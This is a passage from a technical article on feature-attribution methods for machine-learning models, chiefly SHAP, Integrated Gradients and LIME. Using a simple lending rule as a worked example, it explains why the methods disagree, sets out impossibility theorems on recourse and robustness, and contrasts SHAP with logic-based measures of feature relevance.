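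The proofs adapt older results about how people should share the cost of a joint project, and they need minor technical conditions. Since the methods give different results on the cube, no method can satisfy both sets of axioms.

Each additional axiom is reasonable in some settings. If x1 is salary, x2 is bonus and the model uses only total pay, most people would expect credit to be split 5 to 1, as proportionality requires. Demand monotonicity is attractive for the cautious lender. An applicant with an income-based amount of 0.5 and a collateral-based amount of 1 gets an offer of 0.5, and with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits all of it to income. If the income-based amount rises to 5, the offer rises to 1, but income's attribution falls to zero. Under Baseline Shapley, income's attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

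### Three answers from a reference of zero

For the applicant with (5, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), because collateral is the smaller amount along the straight line from the reference to the applicant and so gets all the credit. Baseline Shapley gives (0.5, 0.5), because neither amount can support a loan while the other is zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi give a different pair, (2.5, −1.5), as the Baseline Shapley values for this case, but those figures do not follow from their definition. They come from a different value function, in which an absent feature is left out of the minimum instead of being set to zero. The lender would then offer 5 on income alone, 1 on collateral alone, 1 on both and 0 with neither. Depending on whether a feature is added first or second, income contributes 5 or 0, which average 2.5, and collateral contributes 1 or −4, which average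 −1.5.

Their comment on the example still makes sense for the deletion rule. They describe collateral as the critical variable under Integrated Gradients, and they interpret (2.5, −1.5) as income pushing the minimum up while collateral pushes it down. They do not think either interpretation is obviously better.

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley happen to agree when the typical applicant is the reference. Along the line from (2, 4) to (5, 1), income limits the offer for the first third and collateral limits it for the rest, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, −2), the same as Baseline Shapley. If typical collateral were 8, Integrated Gradients would give (1.8, −2.8) and Baseline Shapley would give (1.5, −2.5).

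### Why interactions force a choice

An interaction is the part of an output that appears only when several features are present together. A list with one number per feature has no separate entry for it, so every efficient method has to assign it to one or more features. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is present, so SHAP splits the prediction equally, whatever the sizes of the values. If two features are 100 and 0.1, their product is 10 and each gets 5.

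They take this as evidence that Shapley values convey little about non-additive models. An equal split is defensible here as a division of credit, because the model's expected output is zero if either feature is missing. It is misleading if a reader takes the numbers to show which value was more unusual, or which would change the output more if increased by one unit.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, describe exactly how SHAP distributes interactions. They write the prediction as a constant plus a term for each feature, a term for each pair, a term for each group of three, and so on. The Shapley value of feature i is then

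φi = fi + ½ · Σ fij + ⅓ · Σ fijk + …

SHAP divides each shared term equally among the features in it. For the cautious lender with reference (2, 4), the terms are a constant of 2, +2 for income, −1 for collateral and −2 for income and collateral together.

This formula shows interactions that are not visible in the final numbers. A user cannot tell from (1, −2) whether the lender's rule has any interaction, since an additive rule could produce the same pair. A feature can even get zero while taking part in several interactions whose contributions cancel out.

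A function can usually be written as a sum of separate effects and interactions in many ways. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that these ways correspond one-to-one with value functions, provided that the value of a coalition depends only on the features in it and the value of the full coalition is the prediction. Choosing how to treat absent features therefore also determines how the function is divided into effects and interactions.

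One remedy is to report the interactions. An interaction index assigns values to groups of features as well as to single features. For the cautious lender, it could return +2 for income, −1 for collateral and −2 for the pair. Bordt and von Luxburg's version, n-Shapley Values, includes groups of up to n features. It gives ordinary Shapley values when n is 1 and the complete sum when n is the total number of features.

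Generalised additive models need no remedy. They add up a separate curve for each feature, so they can be strongly non-linear but have no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that marginal SHAP recovers these curves exactly, apart from a constant, even if the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP generally does so only if the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg also trained such a model on American census data and ran the standard KernelSHAP software on it. The SHAP values for the feature they plotted fell almost exactly on the model's curve. The result extends to models with interactions between at most n features, for which n-Shapley Values and two other indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, all return the same correct terms.

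Real models often have higher-order interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg measured these on four small datasets for an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases. The nearest-neighbour classifier had very strong high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the additive model, so interactions do not necessarily make a model more accurate. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive model.

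Reporting every interaction is rarely practical. Ten features form 1,023 possible groups, and the estimates need a lot of data. In tests on an artificial checkerboard function, the researchers could measure a three-feature interaction precisely with enough samples. They could detect a seven-feature interaction but not measure it precisely, and small samples produced spurious effects for groups with fewer features.

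### Three choices in removing features

Many attribution methods work by removing features and measuring the effect. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that three choices define each of 26 such methods: how to remove a feature, which output to examine and how to summarise the results. The choices are independent, and the researchers combined them to create more than 60 new methods. Gradients and Integrated Gradients are outside the framework because they change feature values without removing features.

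**How to remove a feature.** Some methods replace an absent feature with zero or a default, some blur part of an image, and some train a separate model for every coalition. Others draw replacement values from data, and how they draw them affects the attributions. Marginal SHAP takes all the absent values from the same past applicant, while Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier Shapley method, draws each value separately. For the cautious lender's 100 past applicants, separate draws raise the average offer from 1.6 to 2, because they break the link between high income and low collateral. The attributions change from (0.45, −1.05) to (0.25, −1.25). Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method draws values evenly from each feature's whole range. If both amounts run from 0 to 10, the attributions are (0.23, −2.57).

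Covert and colleagues also point out that two common techniques do not fully remove a feature. Blurring an image leaves large objects visible, and LIME for tables replaces a value with one drawn from outside its bin, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

Explanations can differ because some explain the prediction itself and others explain how wrong it was. Suppose the right offer for the applicant would have been 3, and the lender wants to explain the squared error. Collateral gets all the blame and income gets none, because switching income from typical to actual doesn't change the error. The offer either moves from 2 to 4, which is just as far from 3, or stays at 1.

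For a classifier, the analyst must also choose whether to explain the probability or the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. The two rise and fall together, but their attributions can disagree. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives the SHAP values for logit models and for probit models, which use a slightly different curve to turn a raw score into a probability.

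Their formulas can be applied to a probit model with the raw score 1 + x1 + x2. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the standard deviation is 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. For an input of (0.1, 0.3), the SHAP values of the raw score are 0.1 and 0.3, so x2 ranks first, but the SHAP values of the probability are about 0.16 and 0.10, which puts x1 first. The rankings differ because the probability curve flattens at high scores, so uncertainty about the features lowers the average probability. Most of that uncertainty comes from x1, so learning that x1 is near its mean raises the average more than learning the same about x2. Even at (0, 0), where both raw-score attributions are zero, the probability attributions are about 0.14 and 0.05.

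Kumar and Chandran also considered attributions for the final yes-or-no decision. These jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. The researchers found regions where a feature has a positive attribution for one output and a negative attribution for another, although all three outputs come from the same model.

Methods can also differ in how they summarise the same four offers. Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input, which gives 0 for income and −3 for collateral. Adding each feature alone to the reference gives 2 and −1. With two features, each Shapley value is the average of that feature's two results, so income gets 1 and collateral gets −2. RISE, a method for images, reports the average output when a feature is present, which would be 2.5 for income and 1 for collateral.

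### No linear explanation is faithful everywhere

Han and colleagues organised the choices differently, by the inputs on which each explanation is meant to match the model. Gradients and SmoothGrad use small random changes to the input. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, shrink all the features towards zero together. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion switch features on and off.

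The no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no surrogate fits a non-linear model well in every neighbourhood, also sets a minimum for the failure. In some neighbourhood, the surrogate's worst error is at least as large as the worst error the best linear model would make over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the surrogate fails and builds a neighbourhood around it.

For the cautious lender, with both amounts between 0 and 10, every linear rule is off by at least 2.5 for some applicant. The applicants (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) show why. The third is halfway between the other two, so a linear rule must give it the average of their offers. The lender actually offers 0, 0 and 5, so the best linear compromise is off by 2.5 for all three. The gradient's surrogate, which predicts an offer of x2, is exact for the applicant (5, 1) but predicts 10 for (0, 10), to whom the lender offers nothing.

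Bordt and von Luxburg object to calling SHAP a local approximation. If the lender had a special rule for incomes between 4 and 4.9, the four offers and the SHAP values would stay the same, even though those incomes are close to the applicant's. The dispute is mainly about the word "local". KernelSHAP does fit a linear model, as Han and colleagues say, but the points it uses are mixtures of the applicant and the reference, which may be far from the applicant.

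Han and colleagues propose that users choose a method that recovers the model whenever the model is itself linear. This is a useful minimum requirement, but it offers less guidance for complex models, where methods that meet it can still disagree.

### The lending example's answers side by side

All the answers below concern the same rule, min(x1, x2), and the same applicant, whose offer is 1. The gradient rows give the change in the offer per unit, RISE's row gives average offers, and the remaining rows give shares or changes in tens of thousands of pounds.

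| Reference | Method | Income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| None | SmoothGrad, noise of 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| None | SmoothGrad, noise of 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Typical applicant (2, 4) | Gradient × difference from the reference | 0 | −3 |
| | Occlusion | 0 | −3 |
| | LIME-style surrogate, very narrow kernel | 0 | −3 |
| | LIME-style surrogate, kernel width of 1 | 0.54 | −2.46 |
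| | LIME-style surrogate, very wide kernel | 1 | −2 |
| | Baseline Shapley, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP | 1 | −2 |
| | Adding each feature alone | 2 | −1 |
| | RISE-style average | 2.5 | 1 |
| | Equal shares, without additivity | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Typical collateral raised to 8 | Baseline Shapley | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| | Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP | 1.8 | −2.8 |
| Zero (0, 0) | Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 |
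| | Baseline Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absent features deleted | Shapley value | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 100 past applicants | Marginal SHAP | 0.45 | −1.05 |
| | Conditional SHAP | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| | Path-dependent TreeSHAP, income-first tree | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| | Path-dependent TreeSHAP, collateral-first tree | 0.45 | −1.05 |
| | Quantitative Input Influence | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Even draws from 0 to 10 | Shapley value | 0.23 | −2.57 |

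Income gets positive, negative and zero attributions, and collateral gets positive and negative ones. Neither random sampling nor an unusually complicated model causes any of these differences.

### How often methods disagree in practice

In the best-known study of the problem, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order and their signs.

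The researchers turned these criteria into six measures and compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. For a neural network trained on the Compas criminal-justice data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Agreement was generally lower on German credit records, which have more features.

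The methods disagreed severely when explaining a network that classified news articles by topic. The researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both lists. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

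The pattern on the Compas data suggests that much of the disagreement came from how the methods define a feature's importance. Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradients and SmoothGrad report the change in the prediction per unit of a feature, while the other two methods also multiply by the feature's value. These quantities differ even for a linear model, so they can rank the features differently without either ranking being wrong.

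Krishna and colleagues also noticed that disagreement tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. They suggested that methods may produce different false explanations as models become more complex. Interactions between features are another possible reason, since methods divide interaction effects differently and a model with more interactions has more of these effects to divide.

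In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners each compared five pairs of explanations. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, but this does not measure how common disagreement is, because the study team had picked the examples to cover a range. When participants saw disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and gradient × input 7% of the time. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that it was the usual choice for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve it, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

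Newer studies try to isolate the causes. *GRANITE* (2026) separates disagreements about absent features from disagreements about interactions, and searches for regions of the data in which explanations agree. In its toy example, one feature enters the model only as the linear term 2·x4. The marginal rule returns that term, while the conditional rule adds a non-linear component because x4 is correlated with another feature. Explanations can therefore differ even for a feature that has no interactions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests explanations of flood detection from radar images, emphasises that a single method can also produce different explanations when its settings change.

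*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model and finds that the attributions can differ by model type even when the predictions agree. This is a different problem from methods disagreeing about one model, because each explanation may be correct for its own model.

### Is disagreement a sign of error?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends attribution methods by arguing that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed, because the methods compute different quantities. Choosing between them means choosing which assumptions and axioms to keep. The survey therefore proposes a ten-item checklist to help researchers report those assumptions along with their results.

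The lending example supports much of this defence. Occlusion gives income a value of zero because the prediction would not change if this applicant's income fell to the typical level. Adding income alone gives +2 because a typical applicant's prediction would rise by that much if they had this applicant's income. Both values are correct answers to different questions, so the gap between them does not show that either method has failed.

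But the defence does not apply to every disagreement. If two methods are meant to compute the same quantity for the same model and reference, and their results differ by more than sampling error, at least one is wrong. For example, KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP should match when they use the same reference rows. Deep SHAP fails this test when rearranging a network changes the attributions but not the network's predictions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP also fails as a measure of the function, because it can give income opposite signs in two trees with identical predictions.

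The defence also works only if users have a definite question and know which method answers it. Most participants in Krishna and colleagues' study chose for other reasons, such as a method's reputation or whether its answer looked right. Someone who runs several methods and reports the most plausible result is not answering a different question in any useful sense. The axioms don't always help either, since an applicant who wants to know why the offer was 1 is unlikely to have a view on proportionality.

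Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. In the lending table, three methods return (0, −3), but their results are not independent. Each method starts from the applicant and changes one feature at a time, so each would miss an effect that appears only when both features change.

The same caution applies to training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement one of the training goals, which lets a developer trade it off against the others. This may be worthwhile if the resulting model is simpler and still accurate enough, but it does not help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

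## Can an attribution show whether and how the model depends on a feature?

Even for a linear model, an attribution's sign may not show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, and an attribution near zero may not mean that the feature made no difference, although people often draw both conclusions. For the lender who offers 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2, the applicant with (5, 1) has an attribution of −0.75 for collateral, yet more collateral would increase the offer. An applicant with the typical income of 2 would have an attribution of zero for income, although each extra unit of income adds half a unit to the offer.

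With a linear model, the user can usually recover a feature's coefficient by dividing its attribution by the feature's difference from the reference. For collateral, −0.75 divided by −3 gives 0.25, the coefficient in the lender's model. With other models, the same division can give the wrong slope for the person asking.

### A positive attribution is not advice

For the cautious lender, who offers min(x1, x2), the SHAP values at (5, 1) are +1 for income and −2 for collateral. An applicant who went by the signs would try to earn more, which would not change the offer, and might not mind losing some collateral, which would reduce it. Dividing each SHAP value by that feature's difference from the typical applicant gives slopes of 1/3 for income and 2/3 for collateral, but the true slopes at this point are 0 and 1.

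Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, so interactions cannot cause the problem. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's SHAP value is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, because 2 is the highest the model can give. Yet they might reason that since their x is above average and has helped them, more of it would help further. Someone with x = 1.5 is already past the peak and still has a positive SHAP value, 1.75.

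Choosing a more desirable reference does not make SHAP values usable as advice, as Kumar and colleagues also point out. Suppose the applicant with (5, 1) is compared with someone with (8, 8), who gets an offer of 8. The SHAP values are −1.5 for income and −5.5 for collateral, but raising income alone to 8 would add nothing to the offer, and raising collateral alone to 8 would add 4. The size of each SHAP value is the average of two effects: that of raising the feature now, and that of raising it after the other feature has already been raised to 8.

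### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of models, no way of interpreting the attributions can be reliable. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is efficiency, which the paper calls completeness. The second, which it calls linearity, is that when a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

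Three lenders who ignore collateral illustrate the proof. The applicant has an income-based amount of 5, and the reference is a typical applicant with 2. Offers change linearly between the incomes shown.

| | Offer at 2 | Offer at 4 | Offer at 5 | Offer at 6 | Income's attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | +1 |
| Lender B | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Lender C | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −3 |

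Since collateral doesn't affect the offers, income's attribution is the offer at an income of 5 minus the offer at an income of 2. Income has the same attribution for lenders A and B, but near this applicant A's offers rise with income and B's fall. Lenders A and C make the same offers as each other at every income between 4 and 6, but income's attributions for them have opposite signs because C offers more than A at an income of 2.

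Bilodeau and colleagues use the same plan for the general construction. They choose any behaviour for the model within a distance δ of the explained input. Outside that range they attach a straight line and adjust its slope until the average output over the reference gives the attribution they want. So for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

To turn this into a statement about users, they treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user wants to tell one kind of local behaviour, such as rising, from another, such as falling. They see only the attributions, and follow some rule that converts them into a probability h of answering "falling". The rule's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that rise, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models that fall. Lenders A and B produce the same attributions,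 so the rule must use the same h for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, which gives the theorem:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falling" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on the attributions, however complicated, can guarantee a better combination than such guesses, even if the user knows the explained input and the reference exactly.

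The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the explained input and that the reference includes some values outside the range of interest. A single training case outside that range is enough. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models includes the ones it constructs. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this because they can represent any continuous piecewise linear function.

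### What the theorem leaves open

Linear models do not meet the second assumption, so we can calculate their slope for a feature from the attribution and the reference whenever the feature differs from its reference value. Other restrictions may also help. For example, a lender that has constrained its model so that offers never fall as income rises already knows the direction without an attribution. Knowing that a model has no interactions is not enough, since the models of lenders A, B and C have none.

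Conditional SHAP also falls outside the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for it but say that they would need a different technique.

The theorem limits what a user can learn from the explanation of one input, but explanations of several inputs can reveal more. At incomes of 4 and 6, income's attributions are 0.5 and 1.5 for lender A, and 1.5 and 0.5 for lender B, so the user could tell the lenders apart by comparing these attributions. This agrees with Bordt and von Luxburg's result that marginal SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model. But a user who can obtain explanations at 4 and 6 can also obtain the offers there, and can answer the question from those offers without any attributions.

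The gradient avoids the problem for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a smooth enough model and a small enough range, a rule based on the gradient can detect, with a specificity and sensitivity of 1, whether the output responds to a feature. This works because the gradient depends only on the model's behavior near the explained input, and not on distant points such as the reference, but that also makes the rule weaker for larger changes.

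### How often does the sign mislead?

The theorem is about the worst case, so a method could fail on a few contrived models and still work on nearly all others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated an average over a very simple class of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explained the input x = 1, using a reference in which xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1. The proof also assumes that x averages zero, though the stated result omits this condition.

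The slope at x = 1 is n·a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/n. The attribution is a·(1 − E[xⁿ]) − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds a threshold of at least 2. The slope and the attribution therefore have opposite signs for every a between 1/2 and 2. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it falls in that range 28.6% of the time, so the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of these models. For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and an average x² of 0.6, the output increases with x at x = 1, but the attribution is −0.6.

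They then tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. The tables covered the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in E. coli and the age of abalone. The images were handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained each network's predictions on the same 20 test cases. They found the correct answers by changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and running the network on the results.

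In the recourse task, the user had to say whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher output on average, and answered "raising" if the attribution exceeded a threshold. In the other task, which represents the search for spurious features, the user had to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and answered "yes" if the attribution's absolute value exceeded a threshold. The researchers tried 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

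SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On image data, all five methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so that the slope at one point better reflected how the model behaved nearby.

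The results for SHAP depend partly on the test's decision rule, which compared the raw attribution with a threshold, ignoring whether the feature was above or below the reference. This rule would fail even for a linear model with a positive coefficient, because raising the feature always raises the prediction, but the attribution is positive only for people whose value is above average. That may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average case as its reference than with every feature at its minimum. With the minimum as the reference, no feature can be below its reference value, so the sign of the attribution matches that of the average slope along the path from the reference to the input.

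The experiments are therefore good evidence against the usual way of reading attributions, which Bilodeau and colleagues took from published applications. They are weaker evidence about how much information a careful user could extract. The theorem covers any rule for reading attributions, but it does not show how often a careful rule would fail on networks trained on real data.

### Asking the model directly

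Someone who can run the model can test how it depends on a feature by changing that feature and looking at the output. For the applicant with (5, 1), changing income to 6, 7 or 8 gives an offer of 1 each time from the cautious lender, while changing collateral to 2, 3 or 4 gives offers of 2, 3 and 4. These six runs show that the offer rises with collateral but not with income over the values tested, which neither SHAP value shows.

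Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs such a check needs when nobody knows the model's rule. The user wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. They draw n random values in that range, run the model on each, and report that the feature matters if any output changes. The calculation assumes a limit L on how fast the output can change, so a response of size ε cannot be confined to a vanishingly narrow spike. If the model does not respond, the check never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is given as

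1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the fraction 2ε/(L·δ) is 0.4, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may have to change together, because the fraction is then raised to the power of the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, it falls from 0.4 to about 0.0001. Bilodeau and colleagues say that 90% sensitivity then takes roughly 20,000 runs, and their formula gives about 22,000. They also showed that no other way of choosing the inputs can avoid this exponential growth unless the user knows more about the model.

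The formula can underestimate the number of runs needed because it assumes that there is room on every side of the point where the output responds most. If the model responds only when every feature has moved by nearly the full δ, that point is in a corner of the range, and the region in which a sample would detect the response is halved for each feature. In the worst case, 90% sensitivity then takes 11 runs for one feature and about 22 million for ten.

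Checking a single feature directly still takes fewer model runs than SHAP. KernelSHAP needs about 100,000 model runs to explain one case with the settings that Hwang and colleagues used, 100 reference rows and 1,024 coalitions. The main practical difficulty with direct checks is that users rarely know L for a trained network. Without L, they can still report the responses they find, but they cannot calculate the probability that they missed one.

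A direct check also requires the user to decide which change they care about. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this an advantage and recommend defining the task before choosing a method.

### Advice that changes smoothly

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that no attribution method can guarantee both recourse and robustness for every model. An applicant who wants a better offer needs recourse, which is advice on what they could change to get one. Robustness here means that two almost identical applicants get almost identical advice, which also seems fair.

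Their definition of useful advice is lenient. They treat the list of attributions as an arrow from the person's current position. The arrow may have any length, but it must point towards an input that the person can reach and that would improve the outcome enough. If no such input exists, the arrow may point anywhere. Robustness means that the arrow changes continuously as the person's features change.

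Suppose that f(x) = x², and that a person can change x by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. Moving left works for anyone at or below 0.75, and moving right works for anyone at or above −0.75. If the attribution's sign is to show which way to move, it must be negative below −0.75, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.75, where only moving right works. An attribution that changes continuously with x must therefore be zero somewhere between those points, and a person there gets no advice even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad, for example, returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

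Fokkema and colleagues also tried several methods on a website's check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. In one rejected picture, the two were equally bright, so either darkening or brightening the background would have helped. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative value, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive value. Changing every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped the user.

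A counterfactual explanation, which shows a nearby input with the desired outcome, always provides recourse when some is available. The theorem therefore implies that, for some models, the explanation must change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. For example, if a model rejects points inside a circle and accepts all others, a person just left of the centre is advised to move left, and a person just right of it to move right.

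For some models, the two aims are compatible. Fokkema and colleagues showed that the nearest acceptable input changes continuously if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The cautious lender meets this condition. An applicant needs both amounts to be at least 3 to get an offer of at least 3. The applicant with (5, 1) should add 2 to collateral, the typical applicant with (2, 4) should add 1 to income, and the advice changes gradually for applicants between them.

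A lender who offered the larger amount instead of the smaller would fail the test. Someone at (2.1, 2) would reach an offer of 3 most easily by raising income, and someone at (2, 2.1) by raising collateral. Neither would have reason to complain if both learned of both options. Fokkema and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving people a set of options instead of a single direction. If only one explanation can be given, they would prioritize useful advice over smoothness.

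The result of Fokkema and colleagues covers all attribution methods, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only methods with the two properties it assumes. However, the failure in the theorem can occur at any input, while the conflict that Fokkema and colleagues identify arises where the right advice changes direction.

### When zero does not mean irrelevant

Marginal SHAP gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so a value that differs from zero by more than sampling error shows that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs that combine values from the explained input and the reference. Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores, so a nonzero value does not show that the model uses the feature.

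The converse does not hold for either version, yet researchers have relied on it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values for eligibility criteria to mean that those criteria had no effect on the trials' survival results.

Létoffé and colleagues show how wrong this can be with a small regression tree that has two features, each either 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when x2 is 0 and 3/2 when x2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and only a change in x1 could alter it. The calculation treats all four possible inputs as equally likely.

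| Features present | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| x1 only | 1 |
| x2 only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

If x1 comes first, it raises the average output by 0.25, and if it comes second, it lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP value is zero. Feature x2 contributes 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to x2, which cannot affect the output, and none to x1, which determines it. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values here because the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues constructed continuous models, with a limit on how fast the output can change, that behave in the same way, so the problem does not require a tree with sudden steps.

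### Relevance as a matter of logic

This criticism relies on a precise definition of a relevant feature. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their values in the explained input guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the tree, {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

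The same features are relevant whether one asks what guarantees the prediction or what could change it. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values could be changed to produce a different output.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, developed the criticism for models whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1. One example is a model that returns x2 when x1 is 1, and x3 when x1 is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and x3 is irrelevant because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 guarantee that output. With all inputs equally likely, the SHAP values for x1, x2 and x3 are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125. The irrelevant feature has a nonzero value, though in this example it is the smallest in magnitude. They also found cases in which irrelevant features ranked well above relevant ones.

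Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the value function with one that assigns a coalition 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the tree, only the coalitions that include x1 are sufficient, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for predictions that are not numbers, such as a choice among several diagnoses, because they depend only on whether the prediction stays the same.

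### The reply from averages

A defender of SHAP can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the values are wrong. Kumar and colleagues, although critics of SHAP themselves, describe its values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" For the tree, the question is why the output is 1 when the average is 0.75. Knowing only that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so x2 does help to account for the difference from the average. It plays no part in guaranteeing the output, but SHAP values are not defined as a measure of that.

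The attribution of zero for x1 is an average over the four possible references. Compared with (0, 0), x1 gets +0.5, compared with (0, 1) it gets −0.5, and compared with the two references in which x1 is already 1 it gets zero. The positive and negative effects cancel in the average, but a user who looked at the four results separately would see that x1 affects the model's output.

This reply justifies the calculation, but it also confirms the critics' practical point, since few people who see a zero next to a feature will think of cancelling effects. Comparing with an average can also be odd, as Kumar and colleagues observe, because there may be no case that gets the average output; no input to this tree produces the average of 0.75.

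The corrected scores measure something different from SHAP values, and they depend on the set of possible inputs and the tolerance that the user chooses, much as SHAP values depend on the chosen reference. If the cautious lender's two amounts can be anything from 0 to 10, then collateral of 1 does not guarantee the offer of 1, because someone with an income-based amount of 0.5 would be offered 0.5. Only the two features together are sufficient, so each gets 0.5. If the lender considers only its 100 past applicants, whose incomes were all 2 or 5, collateral alone is sufficient, and the scores become 0 for income and 1 for collateral. Treating offers within 1 of each other as equal, which the definition allows for numerical outputs, also gives (0, 1).

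The corrected scores also leave out information that SHAP provides. They always add up to 1, whatever the size of the offer, and don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A feature that could change the prediction only in one extremely rare case still counts as relevant.

### Computing the corrected scores

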